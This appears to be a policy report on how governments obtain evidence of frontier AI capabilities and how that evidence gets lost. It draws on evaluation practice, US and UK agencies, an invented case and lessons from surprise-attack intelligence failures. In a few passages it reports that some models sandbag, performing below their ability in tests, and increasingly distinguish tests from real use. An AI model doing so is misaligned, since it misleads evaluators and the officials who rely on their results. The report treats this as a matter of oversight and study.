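# How governments learn what frontier AI systems can do, and where the information gets lost

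## From a developer's test result to a government decision

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They can write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Their developers are a small number of companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Before a developer sells a new model, its staff test what the model can do, and some of the results matter to governments. For example, a model that finds unknown flaws in software can help people defend a hospital's network or attack it. Officials then have to decide who may use the model, which systems need repair first and whether to ask the developer to delay the release.

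Those officials rarely get the evidence as soon as the company does. It reaches them through voluntary testing agreements, government institutes that test models, defence and intelligence contracts and, more recently, laws that require reports. Information can be lost at any of five steps: the developer discovers an ability, the developer tells a government, someone in that government understands the information, agencies share it, and an official decides.

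No fixed line separates frontier models from others, so lawmakers have used the amount of computation in a model's training as a stand-in. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) records that the European Union presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and that a US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, set its reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. This measure is becoming outdated because developers now also improve results by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, which a training threshold does not count. Since June 2026 the US government has had a category based on ability instead, the covered frontier model, which is one that the director of the National Security Agency judges to pass a classified threshold of hacking skill.

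Capability information is evidence of what a model can do. It includes test results, records of how people use the model, incident reports and findings by the developer's own staff. Some staff findings may exist only in a message between two engineers.

### Why the developer knows first

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that much of what developers know about their training data, safety problems and internal test results stays undisclosed, and that leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. This lead can last months. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before it released GPT-4. The lead may also grow. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants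 who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models that can do AI research in-house, and only a fifth expected a public release. Twenty people's expectations are weak evidence of what companies will do, though they describe a clear incentive to keep such models in-house.

Outsiders learn about a model on sale from user complaints, independent research, journalism and competitors' analysis. These sources are missing when only the company's employees use a model, and Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, conclude that what outsiders learn then depends on what the company chooses to disclose. They contrast this with nuclear power and pharmaceuticals. The US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors on site with real-time monitoring data, and drug companies must file trial protocols and results with the Food and Drug Administration before and during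 testing. The new AI laws of California and New York, as they stood in January 2026, called for risk summaries and incident reports but gave regulators no independent means of checking them. A regulator also has to know that an internal model exists before it can ask about it.

Developers have a head start in learning what their models can do, but users find abilities after release that the company missed. Governments also have their own knowledge. An intelligence agency may know what a foreign hacking group can already do, and so whether a model would add to the group's abilities.

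### How an evaluation works

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or of how well its safeguards hold. A common format for testing hacking skill is the "capture the flag" challenge. Evaluators hide a piece of text, the flag, in a target computer system, give the model a set of tools and see whether it can retrieve the text. A program can score each attempt, so evaluators can run many.

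Other questions need other tests. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wrote after about a year of testing, describes open-ended question sets that a second AI model grades against an expert's marking scheme. It also describes red teaming, in which specialists probe the model by hand, and uplift studies, which compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. Red teaming is detailed but narrow, and the team usually tries each scenario once. Every score needs a baseline, because completing six tasks out of ten means little until the reader knows how a human expert, or last year's model, did on the same ten.

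A model's test results depend heavily on the tester. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation. Testers can write better prompts, give the model access to a command line or the internet, pick the best of many attempts, have several copies of the model criticise each other, or train it further on the kind of task in question. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research that found gains from such methods comparable to a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation. Safeguards can also hide a model's ability, since a refusal to write an attack doesn't show whether the model could write one. For this reason, developers frequently give the US testing center versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

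The result is a lower bound on the model's ability. Breaking into the target system shows that the model can do so. If it fails, either it lacks the ability or the tester did not find the right prompt or tool, or did not try for long enough, and no number of failures rules out the second explanation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces a passage in which OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Some models have also performed below their ability in experiments, which researchers call sandbagging, and Bengio and colleagues report that models are distinguishing tests from real use more often. Both push test results further below the models' true ability.

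Officials can easily miss that the bound holds only for the tasks the model solved, not for the broad skill that the test's name suggests. A model can pass a multiple-choice test by using shortcuts, and a tester who tunes the model on the same tasks that later count towards the score will overstate its skill. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) makes the general point that benchmark scores reflect accidents of the test environment as well as the ability being tested, so they can overstate or understate that ability.

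The lower bound a tester can establish on a model's capabilities depends on time and access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, in which evaluators send questions and read answers, from grey-box access to some of the model's internal signals and white-box access to all of them, including the ability to retrain the model. Outside evaluators mostly get black-box access, and only for a short time. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluation group, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI estimated that its lightest, automated round of tests would take one to two weeks, including quality checks and the write-up, and that its deepest would take several weeks. A developer and a government can therefore both test honestly and establish different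 lower bounds for the same model, and the developer's will usually be higher because it has had months with the model.

### What a briefing, a test, access and a contract tell an official

In a briefing, the developer's staff tell officials what they have found. A briefing is likely to be the only way officials learn of an unexpected finding that no standard test covers, or of a model still in training. But the developer chooses what to include, and officials cannot check it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) warns of this dependence on incomplete, misleading or selectively reported information.

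When a government runs its own test, the evaluators, rather than the company, select the evidence. The official gets an independent score that can be compared with those of other models. But the score covers only the abilities the evaluators thought to test, in the version of the model they received and in the days they had.

Hands-on access is the vaguest of the terms. In August 2026, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an audience that "we want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that this could mean use through a service the company controls, a copy inside a government environment, or access for security testing. The type of access affects what staff learn. Those who use the company's service see roughly what other customers see, safeguards included, while those with a copy inside a government network can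 try it on problems they could never show the company.

Officials who buy access to a model learn from the contract which uses the company forbids, and from daily work how well the model does the job they bought it for. They learn little about what else it can do. A thousand analysts could summarise documents with a model for a year and never learn that it can also write working attacks. Agencies may also get access later than the public. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models publicly in July 2026, and they reached federal customers through its enterprise service in August. An agency can use a developer's products heavily and know nothing about the model that matters most, which is still in the laboratory.

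### The bodies that receive the information

The US testing center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025 and has been CAISSI since autumn 2026, after President Trump began calling AI "super intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as industry's main point of contact in the government, responsible for signing voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations, mainly of cyber, biological and chemical risks.

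Under the 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as covered frontier models, after consulting other offices. The NSA is an intelligence agency within the Defense Department that collects foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, is the civilian counterpart. It can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, and it works with the operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water.

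The Office of the National Cyber Director, which Congress created in the defence act for fiscal year 2021, has a coordinating role, and its listed duties do not include testing models. Its head is the President's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy, according to the White House's *Office of the National Cyber Director*.

The Pentagon, or Department of Defense, is mainly a customer. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told it and the intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The department has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

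The Director of National Intelligence oversees the US intelligence agencies. Jay Clayton holds the post, and since October 2026 he has also led the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

UK AISI has much the same role in Britain as the testing center has in the United States. It has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes the institute's findings as informing work with companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts.

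### The five steps in one invented case

In this invented case, a developer called Alder has a new, unreleased model that can take over the controllers that run pumps in water plants.

At first, nobody at Alder knows that its new model can take control of a pump. The model solves three of the ten hard tasks in the company's standard hacking test, about as many as the previous model did. Weeks later, an engineer leaves it running overnight with a debugging tool and a copy of a pump controller, and by morning it controls the pump. This discovery depended on one person's curiosity, and without the debugging tool the ability would have gone unnoticed. The finding can still get lost at this step if she mentions it in a team chat and goes back to her work, because the people at Alder who talk to governments won't know about it.

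Her managers do hear about the finding, and they must now decide whether to disclose it. They may hold it back because the model is not for sale, because a description of the attack is itself dangerous, or because the lawyers want to settle terms first. They may also disclose it with too little detail. A slide that reads "improved cyber performance" is true but useless to plant operators. Timing matters as much. If Alder reports the result a week after launch, officials who might have warned the plants beforehand will get it too late to do so.

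Suppose Alder speaks up in time and lends the testing center its model for five days. The evaluators solve four of ten tasks with their own tools and write that the model is slightly better than the last. The engineer's result is in an appendix that doesn't mention the debugging tool or the overnight run. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities that omits how the tester elicited them is only a claim about a test setup. The government has the evidence but has failed to understand it. It might have understood if Alder had added a line about the tool and the overnight run, or if one evaluator had known pump controllers.

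If the evaluators do understand the finding, it still has to reach other agencies. CISA staff can reach the water plants, and NSA staff may know whether foreign hackers are already inside. The testing center's report may never leave the Commerce Department, and the NSA's assessment may be classified at a level that keeps it from plant managers. The confidentiality terms that persuaded Alder to lend the model can also prevent sharing. This is fragmentation, the division of evidence or authority among bodies that do not pool it. Having several bodies need not mean losing information, since two teams that test separately can catch each other's mistakes and one agency can pass a finding to another in a phone call.

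A memo finally reaches an official who can ask Alder to postpone the launch, or get the plants early access so that they can look for their own flaws. She reads it among forty other warnings, most of which will come to nothing. Researchers who study surprise attacks call the one true warning the signal and the rest noise. She doubts the memo and puts it off until after the launch. This is a warning failure, because the evidence existed but did not lead to a timely decision. She lacked receptivity, the readiness to hear a warning and act on it.

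Another official might read the same memo, learn that the plants will finish their repairs before the launch, and also do nothing, although no information has been lost. Bengio and colleagues describe the general predicament as an evidence dilemma, in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for proof can leave people exposed. Inaction alone therefore does not show whether information was lost, or where. Finding out requires knowing who held which piece of evidence on which date. An early loss also hides whether the later steps would have worked. If the engineer's message had never left the team chat, nobody would have found out whether CISA would have got the memo.

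## What research on surprise attacks says about lost warnings

Governments seldom publish who held which evidence and when. They have come closest to doing so after surprise attacks, when commissions of inquiry could question witnesses and read secret files. After Pearl Harbor in 1941, the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973 and the attacks of 11 September 2001, investigators found that people inside the defending government had held evidence of the coming attack. Scholars have argued since the 1960s about why such evidence does not prevent surprise.

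Studies of surprise attacks distinguish strategic warning, which concerns the rise of a threat (Japan is preparing for war), from tactical warning, which concerns the time, place and method of a particular attack. The defenders usually had strategic warning but lacked tactical warning or failed to recognise it.

### Pearl Harbor: noise, divided evidence and wrong expectations

The terms signal and noise come from Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962). Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, found plenty of evidence about Japan. American codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic messages, and The New York Sun's *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94, Defense Analyst* quotes her judgement that the United States had never had "so complete an intelligence picture of the enemy". But evidence pointing to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia looked just as good at the time. Her paper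 *Cuba and Pearl Harbor* (1965) adds that people forget the noise after the event, so anyone who knows the outcome can easily pick out the clues.

The Army and Navy also withheld information from each other in the last two weeks before the attack on Pearl Harbor, according to *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024). On 27 November 1941 the US Navy issued a war warning, but it did not share this with the Army's intelligence staff in Hawaii. It also did not tell them that Japanese diplomats were burning their codes, which embassies do when they expect to leave at short notice. The Army did not tell the Navy that it suspected Japanese weather broadcasts contained coded orders, though this proved a false lead. Both services had orders to tell as few officers as possible, to protect their sources. Copple thinks the Navy's information would have shown Army intelligence that sabotage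 was not the most likely danger.

Yet the two commanders in Hawaii, General Walter Short and Admiral Husband Kimmel, knew of the war warning. Neither acted on the possibility of an air raid on the harbour, although an admiral there had described one in a memo a year earlier. About an hour before the attack, Army radar operators saw a large group of aircraft approaching and reported it at once. The lieutenant on duty took the planes for American bombers due from the mainland and told the operators to disregard them.

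Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Japanese carriers stopped using their radios, and Edward Layton, a U.S. Navy intelligence officer, assumed they were still in home waters. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which reconstructs the case mathematically, concludes that the silence was itself informative and that analysts misread it.

In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling emphasized wrong expectations rather than divided evidence. He wrote that the government was alert and "just expected wrong". Planners tend to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. A possibility they have not studied looks strange, so they think it unlikely and do not study it. The two problems call for different remedies, because an order to share documents can help when evidence is divided but would have done little for the lieutenant, whose expectations were wrong.

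### 1973: leaders who hear the warning and dismiss it

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that major failures of attack warning come mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often hear correct estimates and reject them. He thought that reorganising intelligence agencies could not prevent such failures.

One of his cases is the war of October 1973. Israeli planners counted on 48 hours of clear warning, enough to call up the reserves. Their intelligence service assumed that Egypt would not attack until it had long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles to deter an Israeli counterattack. Insiders called this set of assumptions the Concept. The head of military intelligence therefore watched Egyptian airfields. But according to Copple, Egypt's generals had dropped the opening air campaign from their plan. They had also held large exercises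 near the Suez Canal every year since the late 1960s, which made surges of troops look routine, and just before the war they announced the release of 20,000 reservists. Israel began a partial call-up on the morning of the attack.

In May 1973 the Israeli command rated an attack more likely than it would in October, but none came. Betts reports in a note that the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility because of this error and complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. Ikani (2025) notes in *Beyond the Binary* that Israeli leaders did receive warning but feared that mobilising would hurt the economy and might push Egypt and Syria towards war.

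Betts's evidence against reorganisation comes from comparing Israel with the United States. After the 1973 war, commentators proposed reforms for Israel, including an intelligence adviser to the prime minister, a stronger research department in the foreign ministry and a central evaluation unit. The United States already had an equivalent of each, and its agencies had also failed to foresee the war. Betts also found leaders making opposite mistakes, so a rule that corrects one encourages the other. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974 they gave too much weight to the latest raw reports and too little to finished analysis, whereas in October 1973 officials disregarded raw indicators because the finished analysis contradicted them.

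This is a strong argument against believing in any single cure. It is weaker as a general explanation, because it fits cases in which somebody had given a leader a correct estimate, and nobody had assembled one before 11 September 2001.

### 11 September 2001: agencies that did not pass things on

The 9/11 Commission, which Congress and the president set up, reported in July 2004. It ranked a failure of imagination as the most important, because leaders had not understood how grave the threat was, according to PBS News Hour's *Final 9/11 Report Cites Need for One Intelligence Chief* (2004). The commission is often remembered instead for its findings on divided agencies. Its vice-chairman, Lee Hamilton, told reporters that "need to share must replace need to know", according to The Washington Times (2004), and it called for a single intelligence chief, a post that Congress created later that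 year as the Director of National Intelligence.

*Spying Blind* (Zegart, 2007) makes the fullest argument that organisation was to blame. Zegart interviewed 75 current and former officials and listed 23 missed chances to disrupt the September 11 plot, 11 at the CIA and 12 at the FBI. The CIA's first came in January 2000, when its officers watched a meeting of al Qaeda members in Malaysia and learned that one of them, Khalid al-Mihdhar, held a US visa. The officers lost the group when it flew to Bangkok, because each field office covered a territory and nobody was in charge of following particular people.

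CIA staff failed three times to put known suspects on the State Department's watch list or to alert the FBI. Four times they dealt with FBI colleagues on the subject but left out the important fact. Three more times the agency failed to combine available evidence. Meanwhile, two of the hijackers, al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, lived in San Diego under their own names. Al-Hazmi was in the telephone directory, and both men had contact with an FBI informant.

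The best evidence in the literature that fragmentation can cause a misjudgement comes from a meeting in June 2001, when a CIA analyst showed New York FBI agents a photograph of al-Mihdhar. One agent asked why the CIA had been following him, and the analyst replied that the information could not be passed on. The agent had asked for a specific piece of evidence he lacked, and he had the power to search for al-Mihdhar if he got it.

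Other episodes on the list fit that explanation less well. In May 2001 a CIA official working inside the FBI found the visa information in old cables and concluded that "something bad was definitely up", but he told none of the FBI staff around him. In July an FBI agent in Phoenix warned that Osama bin Laden might be sending people to American flight schools, but his memo never reached the FBI's leadership. Zegart's explanation also covers these cases, because she blames habits and rewards as well as structure. Officers had spent decades learning to guard secrets, and a senior official told her that nobody's career had ever suffered from being too restrictive with them.

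The president did receive a briefing on 6 August 2001, under a headline about bin Laden's determination to strike in the United States. It mentioned about 70 full FBI investigations that the bureau considered related to bin Laden, a number President Bush later said he had found heartening. The number was inflated because the FBI had counted individuals rather than investigations and had included every case of terrorist financing. The briefing left out the visa, al-Hazmi's entry into the country and the Phoenix memo. A warning can therefore reach the head of government and still leave the reader less worried than the evidence justifies.

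Critics replied that anyone can find missed clues once the outcome is known. Zegart's *9/11: Hindsight Bias?* (2007) reports that a dozen unclassified studies made 340 recommendations for reforming US intelligence between 1991 and 2001. Only 35 were fully carried out before the attacks, and 268 led to no action. This is good evidence that officials knew about the weaknesses in advance, but it doesn't show that fixing them would have led the agencies to catch the hijackers. The commission itself said that nobody could know whether any step would have stopped them. The 23 chances are also hard to judge because nobody has counted how many other suspects looked as dangerous as al-Mihdhar and turned out to be harmless. Zegart reports that the National Security Agency took in about 200 million messages and calls in a working day and processed less than 1% of them.

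She also has a useful answer to those who blame inattentive leaders. In December 1999, a customs inspector thought a driver looked nervous and stopped him. He had planned to bomb Los Angeles airport. Clinton's advisers were meeting daily that month because they feared attacks at the millennium, and many later credited those meetings with preventing one. But the inspector's agency was not on heightened alert, and she recalled no warning about terrorists.

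### 7 October 2023: evidence that contradicted a belief

Robert Jervis, a political scientist who had reviewed the CIA's failure to foresee the fall of the Shah of Iran, argued in 2010 that analysts judge new evidence mostly by what they already find plausible. In 1978, the CIA's analysts assumed that the Shah would use force if the protests seriously threatened him. When he held back, they concluded that the threat was not serious, a belief that almost nothing short of his fall could have disproved.

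Jervis's other case was the 2002 judgement by US agencies that Iraq's Saddam Hussein still had programmes for weapons of mass destruction. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) explains that the agencies relied on his earlier use of such weapons, his deception and his repeated obstruction of inspectors. The inference was reasonable but wrong. Jervis concluded that people can be "right for the wrong reasons and wrong for the right ones", which Ikani quotes to argue against grading analysts by results alone.

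The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 is a clearer example of officials rejecting evidence because of what they already believed. Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's plan of attack, which it named Jericho Wall, more than a year beforehand. Officials who had the plan dismissed it as "aspirational" and "totally imaginative". Copple writes that they believed it was beyond Hamas's skill and that Hamas would not risk the Israeli response. A commission had recommended after 1973 that Israeli intelligence make more room for dissenting opinions, but half a century later its analysts again shared a wrong assumption.

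### Precise warnings and receptive officials

Erik Dahl, reviewing Zegart's *Spying Blind*, called it the most comprehensive academic study of the intelligence failures before September 11 but noted that not all experts accept organisation as the main cause. In his own book, *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), he observes that vague strategic warnings are plentiful but rarely lead anyone to act. He argues that leaders act when they get a precise tactical warning and are receptive to it. He contrasts Pearl Harbor with Midway, six months later. Before Midway, Navy codebreakers in Hawaii worked out where and roughly when the Japanese fleet would strike, and Admiral Chester Nimitz trusted them enough to send his carriers to wait for it.

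Dahl's inclusion of successes is an advantage, because most of this literature covers failures and so cannot show which faults were also present when things went well. But receptivity is hard to use as an explanation. If the only evidence that a leader was receptive is that he acted, calling him receptive just restates that he acted.

Copple criticizes the demand for precise warnings. She once watched US officers argue for more than 90 minutes about what an unambiguous warning would look like, and they disagreed more at the end than at the start. She thinks planners who wait for certainty will usually wait too long, so they should prepare measures they can take on ambiguous evidence. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine supports her point. American and British agencies warned of it three months ahead, and the Biden administration believed them, but officials in Paris and Berlin did not. According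 to Ikani, those officials remembered how wrong American intelligence had been about Iraq.

Nikki Ikani, of Leiden University, objects to calling whole cases successes or failures. She grades each case on the analysis, the way the warning travelled, and the warning's political reception, using five grades from full success to complete failure. She applied these grades to three cases.

| Case | Analysis | Process | Political reception |
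|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19, United Kingdom | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the US election, 2016 | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate |
| Russian annexation of Crimea, European Union | Moderate | Near success | Significant failure |

US agencies knew by 2015 that Russian hackers were inside the Democratic National Committee's network, thanks to a Dutch intelligence unit that had broken into the hackers' systems. When an FBI agent phoned the committee, the switchboard passed him to the help desk, and a staff member who took a later call doubted that he was from the FBI. The committee began to cooperate fully after about nine months, and in July 2016 WikiLeaks published 20,000 emails. This may be the closest precedent for warnings between a government and a private organisation, though here the government held the information,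 whereas most information about AI capabilities starts with the companies.

Ikani's grades are her own judgements, and she chose the cases to illustrate the method, not to compare governments. Still, she gave Britain the worse grade for process even though she describes its system as much more centralised than the American one, so centralisation evidently did not guarantee that warnings would be passed on.

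Under her definition, a warning can be politically successful even if officials dismiss it on its merits and don't act on it. This avoids the circularity in Dahl's account, but it requires a record of why they dismissed the warning.

### What pooling evidence adds, and when it misleads

A simple calculation shows how much can be lost when agencies do not share what they know. Suppose officials want to know whether an unreleased model from Alder, the invented developer, can take over pump controllers. They start with a probability of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. The testing center has seen the model solve one unusually hard task. CISA has heard from a supplier that Alder bought a crate of pump controllers. A Pentagon contract officer has noticed that Alder's new terms forbid use on industrial equipment.

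Assume that each indicator has a likelihood ratio of 3: officials would see it three times as often if the model had the ability as if it did not, say in 60% of cases against 20%. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio. An agency with one indicator gets odds of 3 to 19, a probability of 3/22, or about 14%. If the three agencies pool their indicators, and the indicators are independent, the sum is

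1/19 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/19,

which is a probability of 27/46, or about 59%. Each agency working alone would think the ability unlikely. Together they should think it more likely than not.

Pooling can also lower the estimate. Suppose CISA and the Pentagon looked for their indicators and found nothing. Each failed search halves the odds that the model has the ability, since officials would find no indicator 40% of the time if it does and 80% of the time if it doesn't. The testing center's 14% then drops to about 4%, below the starting estimate, and the agencies avoid a false alarm.

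The calculation goes wrong when the indicators share a source. If all three agencies attended the same Alder briefing and each wrote up the same slide in its own words, the three reports contain only one indicator, and the probability is still 14%. An official who treats the reports as independent will put it at 59%. If the reports overlap only partly, so that the second and third each add a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the probability is about 26%. This is a serious danger with AI because so much information about capabilities comes from the developer. To correct for it, an analyst has to know where each report came from, which is the detail agencies most often remove to protect a source.

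Officials then have to choose how much evidence they need before they act. Suppose they face a thousand such questions, and the ability is real in 50 of them.

| Officials act on | Real abilities caught, of 50 | False alarms, of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one indicator | 47 | 464 |
| At least two | 32 | 99 |
| All three | 11 | 8 |

The best row depends on how large the harm is compared with the cost of acting. If acting always averts the harm, it is worthwhile at a 14% chance of harm when the harm is more than about seven times the cost, and at a 59% chance when the harm is more than about 1.7 times the cost. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* makes the same point about 1941. The probability of any particular attack was fairly low, but the consequences were large enough that a warning might still have been worth giving.

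Besides prompting unneeded precautions, a false alarm damages the credibility of the person who raised it, as Elazar found. Before the annexation of Crimea, the Polish and Swedish foreign ministers repeatedly warned their EU colleagues about Russia, but the colleagues dismissed them as hawks. Earlier alerts had also made the Americans less vigilant in 1941, according to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*. With AI, a mistaken official alarm would probably do further harm, because a developer that had delayed a product in response might be slower to volunteer its next finding. Even a correct warning can look false afterwards if officials act on it and the harm never comes.

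### Collection, sharing, belief or decision

The authors agree on more than their summaries suggest. None of them puts the main blame on a lack of raw information, though Copple faults Israeli intelligence in 1973 for watching the wrong things and Dahl wants more precise collection. Zegart quotes Betts's view that even the best intelligence systems will have big failures, and adds that the American agencies were nowhere near the best. The authors still disagree about how much reform can reduce the number of failures, and a handful of famous disasters is not enough evidence to settle the question.

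A convincing case that division between agencies caused a misjudgement needs a person who lacked a particular piece of evidence and would have judged differently with it. The New York FBI agent fits that description, but the Israeli officials of 2023 and the radar lieutenant do not. Such division can therefore cause a warning failure, but warnings also fail without it, and pooling evidence may only make an agency more confident in a mistaken belief.

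Betts and Wohlstetter both point out that analysis and decisions influence each other. Analysts learn which conclusions their leaders will read, and leaders' plans determine which evidence looks relevant. Someone may receive a report, misunderstand it and decline to act on it in a single meeting. Establishing whether the misunderstanding or the decision came first requires documents from the time or good testimony.

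### How far the comparison with AI holds

Japan and Egypt were enemies preparing attacks, so they concealed their plans and fed the other side false evidence. Officials can question an AI developer, a law can require it to answer, and it may want the government to know what its models can do. It also has commercial reasons to withhold information or flatter its product, so the likely distortions are omission and selective emphasis. Some models have performed below their ability in tests, which can mislead the developer's evaluators as well as the government's.

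This literature barely covers why a private AI developer would tell a government what it has found. In classic cases such as Pearl Harbor, the defending government had collected the evidence itself, and researchers asked what its own people did with it.

In one respect, AI capabilities are also easier to assess than an opponent's intentions. Wohlstetter observed that intelligence predictions rest on moves that an opponent can almost always reverse, which is why analysts hesitate to make bold claims. Nobody can cancel a model's ability in the same way. If a model can break into a pump controller on Monday, evaluators with the same version and tools can test it again on Friday. Officials still have to judge intentions when they ask who will use the model and for what. Before the 7 October attack, Israeli officials misjudged both what Hamas could do and what it would risk.

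After a surprise attack, investigators can tell which reports were signals and measure delays against the date of the attack. A dangerous AI ability may emerge gradually, go unnoticed, and spread for months without any incident. Investigators could use the model's release date instead, but internal use can begin earlier and harm can come much later. If no incident follows, nobody may ever find out whether an ignored warning was right.

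Few researchers have applied this work to AI. Langan Riekhof and Lin, writing for the Hoover Institution in May 2026, cite Wohlstetter and Betts and extend the idea of strategic surprise to technology. They argue that such a surprise needs no hostile intent and can come at any point from a discovery to its long-term side effects. They define it as a surprise that overturns planning assumptions, changes a strategic field and requires a major response.

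Langan Riekhof and Lin's AI example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model shocked American policymakers in early 2025. Most AI researchers were not surprised, because the company's progress was visible in publications, patents and commercial activity. Langan Riekhof and Lin blame too little contact between officials and researchers, and a belief that export controls on advanced chips would hold China back. But Chinese engineers had tailored their software to the chips they had. This explanation combines a failure to share information with a failure of expectation, much as Schelling and Wohlstetter did in explaining the surprise at Pearl Harbor in 1941.

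However, the example takes up only one text box, and it does not trace which officials received which information or consider whether more contact would have changed their minds. It also concerns a foreign rival whose work was largely public, whereas an American developer's most important finding may be in an internal test log that no outsider has seen.

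## Voluntary commitments and the first government tests, 2023 to January 2025

The US government first sought such findings by asking the companies for voluntary commitments. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments with the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The second commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) was to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Companies had to set up or join a forum for exchanging standards and news of risks, and to engage with governments "as appropriate". The text did not set a deadline, name an office to receive the information, or list findings that companies had to pass on.

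Two other commitments affected what officials could learn. Companies agreed to have people inside and outside the firm test whether new models could hack, copy themselves or help with biological weapons. They also agreed to publish their safety evaluations, but could leave out results on dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to disclose. The exception is reasonable, since a published attack method helps attackers. But companies did not commit to giving these results to a government, so they could most easily withhold the findings that mattered most for national security.

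The July text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, which exempted companies that were still catching up. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best.

### Scoring the promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the wording of the eight commitments. They looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

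The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. Scores on information sharing depended heavily on what the researchers counted:

| Indicator | Companies that met it, of 16 |
|---|---|
| Joined a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Shared information with other companies | 9 |
| Joined a forum that demonstrably shares information on risks | 7 |
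| Shared non-public information with a government | 2 |

All 16 met the first indicator because they belonged to a consortium that the US testing center had set up. The researchers found no evidence that members shared confidential information with the government through the consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the last indicator, through their 2024 agreements with the testing center.

More than two of the 16 companies probably told a government something. Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found no public evidence, and the companies had never promised to publish what they shared with officials. Several signatories, such as Adobe and Salesforce, also had no frontier model to report on. The zeros for Google, Microsoft and Meta are more informative, but the researchers could not see confidential channels, and by the end of 2024 the US government had a compulsory one. They have firmer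 grounds for criticizing the design of the commitments, because the White House created no way to check whether companies kept them.

### Compulsory reports under Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model" (Federal Register, 2023). This meant a large general-purpose model that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. A model counted even if safeguards prevented users from accessing that ability.

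A company had to report its current and planned training, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how it protected them, and the results of its red teaming. Until NIST wrote guidance on red teaming, the company had to include the results of any tests on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

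Until the department set its own criteria, the duty applied to training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10<sup>23</sup>. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any that could in theory perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. A cluster at that limit, running at full speed, would take 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or about 12 days, to reach the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold.

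The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The reports went to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office best known for export controls. On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. Three days later, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that agencies had compelled developers of the most powerful systems to report information, "especially AI safety test results".

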